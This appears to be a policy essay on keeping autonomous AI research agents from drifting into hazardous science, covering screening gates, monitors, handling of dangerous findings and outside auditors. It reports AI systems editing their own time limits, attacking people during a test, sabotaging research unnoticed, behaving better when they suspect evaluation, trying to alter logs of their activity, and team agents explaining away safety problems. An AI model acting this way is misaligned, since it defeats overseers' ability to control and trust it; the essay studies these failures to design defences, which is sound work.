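|---|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 4.75 | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| With the cumulative record | 4.81 | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| With the check on tool sequences | 4.78 | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| SciTrace, with both | 4.89 | 93.0% | 92.5% |

The check on tool sequences accounts for most of the improvement in tool use. The record adds little by itself, but the two parts together raise refusals by 6 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Warnings about tools may help the later stages recognise a dangerous project, which would explain the larger combined effect. The safety score rises only slightly, partly because SafeScientist already refused most tasks and a refusal receives the maximum score.

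A test more relevant to drift used 80 cases in which SafeScientist had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace flagged 63 of them (79%). It did best in biology and medicine (83% each) and worst in information science (64%, or 9 of 14). In one case it missed, three ordinary database queries combined to reveal sensitive information about employees.

These sequences averaged 3.5 tool calls and never exceeded seven. A real project may involve hundreds, and the dangerous ones may be far apart. The tasks also came from SafeScientist's benchmark of high-risk research, so most started close to a hazard. The result shows that SciTrace can often detect a dangerous combination of steps, but not that it would detect a safe project gradually becoming dangerous.

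Swaminathan and colleagues also tested SciTrace against a malicious agent that tried to persuade the other agents gradually. SciTrace resisted 65% of these attempts, compared with 39% for SafeScientist. An agent that drifts without malice would presumably be less persuasive, but it would also show fewer signs of bad intent.

Relying on GPT-4o as a judge weakens all these results. Its labels determined which of the 80 sequences counted as dangerous, so the 79% partly measures how often SciTrace's results match an older model's labels. The researchers did not report how often SciTrace flagged harmless sequences. Some of their other figures are also doubtful.

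SciTrace takes 37% to 44% longer to run, mostly because of extra calls to the model, and developers could reduce the delay by combining some of the checks. A more serious limitation is that SciTrace finds its earlier safety checks by matching keywords, so it may miss the same hazard under another name. It would need a better memory to handle reworded proposals.

### Choosing between the remedies

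No single remedy deals with every cause of drift:

| Remedy | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charter of allowed topics | The agent looks for new subjects | A dangerous project can fit an allowed topic |
| New approval when the aim changes | Results lead to a different question | Somebody has to notice the change |
| Limit on cycles or attempts | The agent runs for a long time or resubmits ideas | It also interrupts safe projects |
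| Hazard terms in the objective | Software can measure the hazard | High scientific value can outweigh the penalty |
| Periodic review of the trajectory | Small steps add up | Harm may occur between reviews |

A short charter can strongly affect which topics an agent chooses. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built an agent that chooses its own research question, then revised the agent's instructions during 13 trial runs. A short passage in the instructions defined the research area, and when its wording changed, the topics the agent considered and chose also changed a great deal. The study didn't test safety, and other changes between runs may have contributed. But the result suggests that people can steer an agent's choice of topics without approving every idea.

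The charter should be more than a paragraph in the agent's instructions, because the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues readily ignored rules. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system for research on robot navigation. The system kept the robot's sensors, the simulated environment and the scoring fixed, and a review gate checked each experiment against these limits before it ran. The agent also had to record its prediction beforehand and couldn't change it later.

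Zhang and colleagues ran this system twice, with and without a program that represented a human researcher's preferences. In both runs, the agents rejected about three quarters of their own hypotheses, whereas an earlier version had tended to just refine the current best result. The preference program changed the topics but did not improve the best score from training. Because both runs used the fixed records and limits, the comparison can't show how much those features helped. Drift in this study also meant pursuing a higher score, not moving toward dangerous work. Even so, a fixed record of the original aim would make it harder for an agent to redefine a project after the fact.

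A gate that requires new approval when plans change works best if it compares each plan with the last aim a person approved. If it compares each plan only with the previous one, an agent can drift far from that aim in small steps without triggering a review. Sheth and colleagues suggest a novelty budget, which limits how much each new output can differ from the one before. This would slow the drift and give reviewers time to react, but it wouldn't limit how far the agent eventually goes. They also propose keeping exploration within a set distance of known safe behaviour, which would set that limit if somebody can define the distance sensibly. Under the July 2026 policy, a PI must already tell the funder when the research aims change, and software that compares new plans with the approved aims could alert the PI to a change.

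Limiting the number of cycles between reviews shortens the time before somebody notices a problem, though it doesn't make any single cycle safer. Suppose each cycle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a project into a hazardous area. An agent that completes 1,460 cycles between annual checks has a 77% chance of getting there before the next check. If it has to stop for review every 50 cycles, the chance is about 5% in each period, and a reviewer has an opportunity to catch the problem within 50 cycles. The agent must not be able to change the cycle counter, because *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that The AI Scientist edited its own time limit.

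Including a hazard penalty in an agent's objective is attractive in fields such as drug discovery, where software can estimate toxicity, but a simple penalty lets high scientific value offset danger. If a proposal's score is its scientific value minus twice its hazard, an idea with a value of 9 and a hazard of 3 scores 3, and outranks a harmless idea with a value of 2, which scores 2. A firm upper limit on hazard would prevent this trade-off. An agent may also learn to lower the estimated hazard without lowering the real one, so the gate should use a different measure from the one in the agent's objective.

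Periodic review covers the most causes of drift because the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. Co-Scientist's meta-review already looks for problems across its research directions. Automated review can help but has clear limits. A monitor that Das and colleagues built to read an agent's reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool did the damage. A reviewer should therefore examine the agent's tools and actions as well as its reasoning.

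A reviewing model might also adopt the drift it is supposed to detect, as some models did in the study by Menon and colleagues when they inherited a long history. It would probably be safer to show the reviewer the approved aim and the latest plan before the agent's account of how it got there. For human reviewers, the main constraint is time. At six hours a cycle, 50 cycles take twelve and a half days, so a two-hour review every 50 cycles would take about five hours a month per agent. A university with a few agents could manage that, but a company with thousands would need software to select which projects a person should read.

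## What should happen when a result turns out to be dangerous?

When an agent gets a dangerous result, it should stop at once, and someone should restrict access to every record of the finding. A named person should then decide, with expert help, whether to publish it. This procedure is needed even when there are earlier gates, because a harmless project can produce a dangerous finding that nobody predicted. Human institutions have often dealt with such findings only when a paper was ready. An agent's findings need to be handled sooner, because they are also stored in logs, code and shared memory.

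### The mousepox experiment

In the late 1990s, scientists in Canberra were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control plagues of mice. They used an altered mousepox virus, which doesn't infect people. The altered virus was far deadlier than the natural one, killing mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox and many vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the finding might have helped somebody make a human virus that could overcome a vaccine. The team published the finding in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001.

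A gate that screened projects by topic would have passed this one, because its purpose was pest control. Two other Canberra researchers, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal later that year that earlier work had made the result predictable. If they were right, a specialist could have warned the team, but a general reviewer would probably have missed the danger. Even the July 2026 policy might not have covered the experiment, since the altered virus threatened only mice. The danger to people came from what readers might learn about other viruses.

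The clearest warning was that the team expected infertile mice and got dead ones. Software could look for similar mismatches in an agent's work if the agent recorded a prediction before each experiment, as Zhang and colleagues required in their robot navigation study. A surprise that points toward serious harm should stop the loop. Most surprises in research are harmless or mistakes, so the check should consider the kind of surprise as well as its size.

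### Two papers on bird flu

The scientists in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu had deliberately sought their results. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. By 2011, each team had a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

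In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, and following it required a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, which did not exist. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In late March, the board read revised versions and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

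The reversal was defensible because the revised papers explained the risks more clearly and the results could help health agencies watch for similar changes in wild viruses. But the board was consulted too late to influence anything except the papers. The viruses already existed in two laboratories, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and editors and peer reviewers had read the full manuscripts. Redaction might have slowed the spread of the details, but nobody could have been sure of recovering every copy.

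### What journals and preprint servers check

The U.S. Government still leaves most decisions about publication to the journals. Its July 2026 policy advises them to consider setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and suggests editors could examine such manuscripts more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must describe in their cover letter their precautions, any funding conditions on how they handle information, and the status of the IRE's review.

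The policy also allows a project's risk mitigation plan to include telling publishers about the research before submitting a manuscript. This is probably more useful than the cover letter because it gives the editor time to find suitable reviewers before the full paper circulates.

In 2003, editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals jointly stated that a paper should be changed or rejected if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. But in a survey of biomedical journal editors that David Resnik and colleagues published in 2011, fewer than one in ten reported a written policy on dual-use research.

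Preprint servers have less time and fewer experts than journals. bioRxiv, a large server for biology, screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. On arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science, moderators mainly check that a paper is scholarly and in the right category. In October, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a preprint cap at arXiv among the week's news. A cap can reduce the number of papers moderators have to read, but it doesn't help them recognise dangerous ones.

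An AI company can also publish without a journal or preprint server. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematics problems on the code-sharing site GitHub. It withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers came from a model OpenAI had not released, and that mathematicians who advised the company called them "the beginning, not the completion".

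A reviewer who spent two hours checking each manuscript for hazards would need 1,444 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Even a 20-minute first look at each would take about six weeks. GitHub doesn't review papers before users post them, so any check had to happen inside OpenAI.

Withdrawing a paper works reasonably well for a faulty proof, because mathematicians can stop relying on it, but it helps much less with a dangerous result, because anyone who downloaded the paper on the first day still has a copy. Most pure mathematics isn't dangerous, but two months later AI companies disclosed mathematical findings that were.

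### The encryption findings of 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal centre that works with AI developers. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

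The government asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

The findings were less surprising than the mousepox result because the companies were deliberately testing what unreleased models could do in cryptography. People were therefore watching for a dangerous result and knew whom to tell. An agent that reached a similar result while working on something else might have nobody watching.

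The public learned about the findings in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a separate matter, a theoretical weakness in some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Two days later, the NSA urged faster replacement of older encryption and mentioned undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. The same day, it and other US authorities said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

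Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail encouraged increasingly dire speculation. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and couldn't yet share all the details. But in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he named two widely used types of encryption that people should assume were affected. Neither the government nor the AI companies had identified the affected standards. A warning like Prince's helps defenders decide what to replace first, but it may also show attackers where to look.

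### Careful disclosure or a pause

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. The internal safeguards are especially important because an unreleased model that found a weakness once could presumably find it again for another employee or agent.

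The statement announced no pause and defended continued research. It cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an article written the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. Goldwasser supports coordinating with security agencies and disclosing results carefully when defenders need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempts to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would make the same argument.

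She and the companies largely agree. The companies' secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings or helping to judge their importance, which is a real loss in a field that relies on open scrutiny. That loss seems acceptable for a limited period while people replace the affected systems.

The strongest evidence for Goldwasser's view is that two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. Other researchers may well do the same, so a pause in America can delay such discoveries for only a limited time. It also delays defenders. Geo News reports that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

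One advantage of a pause is that nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted a strong government role and said on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when" in research on code-breaking.

The dispute continued after the joint statement. Geo News reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at significant findings. On 8 December, the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" but protecting AI companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). That contradicts the tone of the earlier reports, but in the passages the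 newspaper quotes, the agency doesn't say whether it had requested a pause.

The case for continuing the research is stronger in cryptography than in some other fields because a fix is available. Newer encryption standards don't share the undisclosed weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. Further research also tests whether the replacements are sound. If an agent discovered how to make a virus evade a vaccine, a replacement vaccine might not be ready, and more research could increase the danger before it produced one.

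### Where an agent's findings go

A human scientist can often delay telling colleagues about a worrying result. An agent usually records a result automatically, and other parts of the system may read it within minutes. A final reviewer like SafeScientist's, which only edits the paper, would leave the other copies untouched:

| Where the finding is | How it spreads | How to contain it |
|---|---|---|
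| Logs and transcripts | Engineers, monitors and outside evaluators read them | Move them to a restricted store and record who has opened them |
| Shared memory or idea archive | Other agents use it to choose their next experiments | Block access, then restore a version from before the result |
| Code, data and designs | Someone can repeat the work without reading the paper | Remove them from shared folders, including older versions and backups |
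| Later prompts and summaries | The agent carries the finding into new work, sometimes in different words | End the session and start again from an earlier state |
| Outside services | A model provider or cloud laboratory may keep a copy | Ask the provider to restrict or delete it |

Suppose ten agents read the same memory at the start of each six-hour cycle. If a dangerous result stays there for a 60-hour weekend, they will read it up to 100 times in total. The July policy gives a PI 24 hours to report possible DGOF research, and even in that time each agent could complete four cycles. The software should therefore block access to a result as soon as a check finds a possible hazard, before any human has assessed it.

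It is better to move the originals to a restricted store and remove the working copies than to delete everything. Investigators need the records to establish what happened and which agents used the result, and the July policy requires IREs to keep the records needed to show compliance.

If an agent has summarised a dangerous result or built it into a new program, a search for the original words would miss those copies. The system should therefore record which agents read each item and what they produced afterwards, so that people can trace the result through later work. Developers should also keep the restricted logs out of training data, or a future model might learn the result from them.

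### A procedure for dangerous results

An agent's operator could follow these five steps:

1. **Stop.** Software halts the agent that produced the result and any other agents that have read it. If the experiment is physical, the equipment first brings it to a safe state, and a trained person secures the materials.
2. **Contain the records.** The system blocks access to the finding and cancels any message, upload or order that is waiting to leave. It also suspends the agent's permission to publish.
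3. **Tell a named human.** The alert goes to one person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. It gives the project and the general type of hazard but not the finding itself, because an alert sent by email is another copy.
4. **Assess.** A small group decides whether the result is real, how much harm it could do, how easily others could discover it, and who could reduce the danger. The group should work from the existing records where possible, since repeating an experiment could create more of a dangerous product.
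5. **Decide.** The group recommends full publication, redaction or withholding, and sets a date to reconsider the decision.

The agent must not be able to override any of these steps or clear its own result. It can answer specific questions during the assessment, but only in an isolated session that no other agent can read.

The choice at the end depends partly on who needs the information:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main difficulty |
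|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Many defenders need the details, or the details are already widely known | Nobody can take the paper back |
| Redact | The conclusion is useful without the method | Someone must decide who may see the rest |
| Withhold | The possible harm is severe and defenders need time to respond | Others may find the same result, and rumours may spread |

Researchers who withhold a paper can still tell selected people what they found. The cryptography findings remained unpublished, but the companies told the government about them, and at least one company that runs internet infrastructure received a briefing. A biologist could similarly tell vaccine developers about a threat without giving them every detail of the experiment.

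If the alarm was false, the operator can restore the records and let the agent continue. This may delay the work by only a few hours if an expert is available, so operators can tolerate a sensitive alarm. If the hazard was real, the agent should restart from a state before the result, with new limits on the topic. Those limits should name a broad category, because the agent would learn the finding from a precise instruction to avoid it.

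### Who could run the procedure

An American university already has most of the people it needs to handle a dangerous biology result. The PI could receive the alert, with the university's DGOF contact as her deputy, and the IRE could assess the result. The July policy tells universities to protect sensitive information that IRE members see, for instance with non-disclosure agreements. The PI should help explain the experiment but shouldn't make the final decision about publication, because she may want credit for the discovery or fear a penalty.

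A company could make a security or safety officer who doesn't report to the research team responsible for handling dangerous results. That officer would need authority to keep the agent stopped and a list of outside specialists who had already signed confidentiality agreements. Without the list, finding a virologist or cryptographer could take days, and the officer might have to describe the hazard to several people before one agreed to help.

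Governments may need to assess findings that could affect a whole country. The NSA has the expertise to judge a weakness in encryption, but it also breaks codes, so it may want to exploit a weakness that the public needs repaired. Giving the NSA an exclusive first look at new findings would therefore be risky. Sending each report to CAISI at the same time, as the companies reportedly did in the summer, would inform at least one agency that has no code-breaking mission.

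## Who should do the screening?

AI models are fast enough to check every idea a research agent has, but they share many of the agent's weaknesses. People are slower but can be held accountable for their decisions. It is probably best for a model other than the agent's own to read every proposal, and for a named person to have the power to stop the doubtful ones. Committees can then concentrate on the most severe hazards, and outside examiners can check whether the gates work.

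### Seven candidates

A screener is the person, group or program that decides whether work passes a gate. The main candidates differ in what they know, how quickly they can decide, how independent they are, and who is responsible if they make a mistake:

| Screener | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The whole project | Seconds | None | The operator |
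| A second copy of its model | The same general knowledge, plus whatever it receives about the project | Seconds | Little | The operator |
| A different model | Possibly different hazards | Seconds | Partial | The operator |
| A predictor without goals | Unproven | Probably seconds or minutes | High, if it works as intended | The operator |
| The human operator | The laboratory and the purpose of the work | Hours | Independent of the agent, but wants the project to succeed | The operator personally |
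| An institutional committee | Several specialties | Weeks | Fairly high, though the institution benefits from the work | The institution |
| An outside examiner | Practices at several organisations | Weeks or months | Depends on its contract and funding | The examiner, mainly through its reputation |

People can be too slow to do the screening. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million records after finding a fourth break-in by one of its models. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 80 years of full-time work. But Anthropic had also used AI to run its first, smaller search, which missed the fourth break-in.

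### The agent, its copy and a different model

An agent has more information about its project than any reviewer. It has read the literature and the earlier results, and it can consider hazards before anyone has written a plan. Asking it to do so takes almost no effort and could prevent many honest mistakes, such as an experiment that combines two incompatible chemicals.

An agent can recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. During a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

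The agent's judgement is therefore more useful if something else acts on it. Outside software could ask the agent the question in a separate session and block the experiment if the answer indicated serious harm.

A second copy of the agent's model could do the screening in a separate session. The copy can understand any science that the agent understands, and if it sees only the plan, it has no long history to distort its judgement. But it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent, and an argument that convinced the agent will probably convince the copy too.

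A model from another developer was trained differently, so it may notice something the agent's model misses. But models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so some of their mistakes will overlap. Using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The choice of monitor matters because the models in RefusalBench refused from 3% to over 90% of harmless requests.

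### Three gates with the same blind spot

Suppose three gates check every proposal and each misses 10% of the hazards. If their misses are independent, the chance that a hazard gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each gate's misses are hazards that no gate can detect. These make up 5% of all hazards, and they always get through. Each gate misses about 5.3% of the remaining hazards, so only about 0.015% of those get past all three. The combined miss rate is just over 5%, about 50 times the rate for independent gates.

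With 10 hazardous proposals a month, three independent gates would miss one roughly every eight years. Gates with the shared blind spot would miss one every two months, and adding a fourth gate of the same kind would barely help. Replacing one of the three with a reviewer who misses 20% of hazards, but whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other gates, would help much more. It would reduce the share of hazards that get past all three to about 1%, even though the new reviewer alone misses more hazards than the gate it replaced.

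More gates also produce more false alarms. If each gate wrongly flags 2% of 9,990 harmless proposals, and these mistakes are independent, the three gates together will flag about 587 harmless proposals, compared with about 200 for one gate. Similar gates would flag many of the same proposals, so they would add less work but also less protection.

The size of the shared blind spot in this example is invented. An operator could estimate the real one by giving every gate the same set of known hazards and counting the ones they all missed. The estimate would still leave out hazards nobody has thought of.

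### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of screener, called Scientist AI. Despite its name, it would not pursue goals or run projects as an AI scientist usually does. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

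As a guardrail, it would work in three steps:

1. An agent proposes an action.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability of each of several harms if the action goes ahead.
3. The guardrail compares those probabilities with limits that people have set, and blocks the action if any of them is too high.

For example, a laboratory might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that an experiment releases a dangerous organism. The guardrail would then block an experiment with an estimated chance of 1 in 10,000, even though that experiment would almost certainly be harmless.

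An AI agent that reviews another agent's work might let a hazard through to complete its own task. A predictor has no task to complete, so it lacks this incentive. Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the predictor from influencing events through its predictions. One method is to ask it what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. They expect the predictor to become more accurate with more computing power because its training would have a single best solution.

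If earlier work did make the mousepox result predictable, such a predictor might have warned the team, because its prediction would not have been based on the project's harmless purpose.

However, the 2025 paper presents a research plan rather than a tested guardrail. The estimates might be least reliable for truly new experiments, which most need checking. People would still have to decide which harms to count and how much risk to accept. A system that predicts harm accurately could also help someone who wants to cause it, so its operators would have to restrict who could ask it questions.

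### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang and colleagues argue that developers should prioritize safeguards over more powerful capabilities. Agents become harder to monitor as they approach or surpass human abilities, and in 2024 they were already better than most non-experts at some chemical design tasks. On this view, a developer who grants autonomy first may later find that nobody can supervise the agent properly.

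Tang and colleagues divide the safeguards into three groups:

- **Human regulation:** training and licences for users, regular audits of usage logs, and safety standards for developers
- **Agent alignment:** better decisions and greater awareness of risk in the agent itself
- **Agent regulation:** oversight of the agent's tools and of how it responds to feedback from its surroundings

Licensing users helps less when the agent chooses its own topics, but audits and tool controls still work. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback can be scarce, uneven or of low quality.

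A human operator is still the natural choice to approve a doubtful project. She knows what the laboratory is for, can inspect the equipment and ask colleagues for advice, and is already accountable to the funder if she is the principal investigator.

The main worry about human approval is that it will become a formality or a bottleneck. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, an operator who approved every flagged proposal without reading it would be right about 96% of the time, so she might not notice for months that her approval had become meaningless. If she read every flagged proposal carefully, the workload would give her employer a strong reason to loosen the gate.

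This is a good argument against asking a person to approve everything, but a weak one against putting safeguards first. A laboratory can begin with strict limits and relax them when it has evidence that its gates work. It can also reserve human approval for decisions that need judgement, require a short written reason for each, and include some known hazards among the requests to reveal careless approvals.

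### Naming a safety lead

When several agents share a project, each may leave safety to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. Each team ran on a single model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to sacrifice. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the software caught.

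Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

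Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The connection was much weaker in the news task.

The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, requiring agents to report concerns to the project manager was also not enough. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file in the project, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the whole team received.

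These teams were balancing safety against cost, which is different from screening research for hazards. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labelled their behaviour. But the experiment is a useful test of having copies of a model check each other, which is probably the cheapest form of review a developer could set up. It suggests that somebody needs to be responsible for the whole project and have the power to change it.

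An AI safety lead could do the screening inside the research loop, but a person should have the same authority, because the AI lead may share the team's blind spots. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote consulting proposals, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised their ethics score above a single agent's. A safety lead should likewise not take orders from the agents whose work it checks.

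### The agent writes the documents its reviewer reads

An agent usually writes its own research plan, laboratory notes, summaries and final paper, so a reviewer who reads only these documents is checking the agent's description of the research. Human scientists describe their own projects too, but a committee can question them, talk to their colleagues and consider their reputation. An agent can also produce far more text than anyone could check.

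The documents may be misleading even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. The agent may leave out a hazard it didn't notice, lose an important detail in a summary, or believe a bad argument. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and they warn that such reasons could make monitoring harder.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and fully identified only 17% of the sabotage.

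Reviewers should therefore have evidence from sources other than the agent's own writing, such as the software's log of tool calls, orders to suppliers and readings from instruments. Before reading the agent's plan, a reviewer could work out from the code and materials what the experiment would produce. If the plan described something different, the project would need a closer look. This takes longer than reading a summary, so it makes most sense for flagged proposals and physical experiments.

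Giving reviewers different evidence also helps with shared blind spots. Three excellent reviewers will all miss a dangerous step if they rely on the same summary and it leaves that step out.

### Models that suspect a test

A laboratory has to test its screeners, but AI models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

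*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may still behave normally, so Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that its suspicion had affected a specific choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse.

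A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

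If a research agent behaves better in tests, the tests will understate how often it proposes something hazardous. An AI reviewer might also be more careful in a test than in its daily work, and the laboratory would then overestimate how many hazards its gate catches. One solution is to put known hazards among the ordinary proposals, unlabeled and in the same format. Real proposals from the past would probably be more convincing than invented ones. Unannounced checks are useful with human reviewers for much the same reason.

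### Committees and outside examiners

A committee can combine knowledge that no single reviewer has. A virologist might recognise a danger that the operator and several AI models had missed, and a security specialist might realise that the result would be easy to misuse. Discussion also helps in deciding how much risk to accept, because technical knowledge alone can't settle that. Committees are too slow and expensive for routine ideas, but a delay of a few weeks is reasonable for a project that could cause an epidemic.

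An outside examiner can assess whether the institution's own gates work well. It can also compare several organisations, and may be willing to publish findings that a company would rather keep private. The best-known example is METR, whose access to Anthropic changed considerably during 2026.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's August risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

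Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. In its November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

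METR has also examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their written reasoning.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should have expertise, hold no shares in the company it evaluates, and not depend on that company financially or operationally. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies for its services but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grantmaker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.

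METR has substantial support from elsewhere, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges would prefer a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers. There are also only six examiners for the about 30,000 agents at work in Anthropic's systems, or 5,000 each, so they can examine how the company's gates work but not the agents' individual research ideas.

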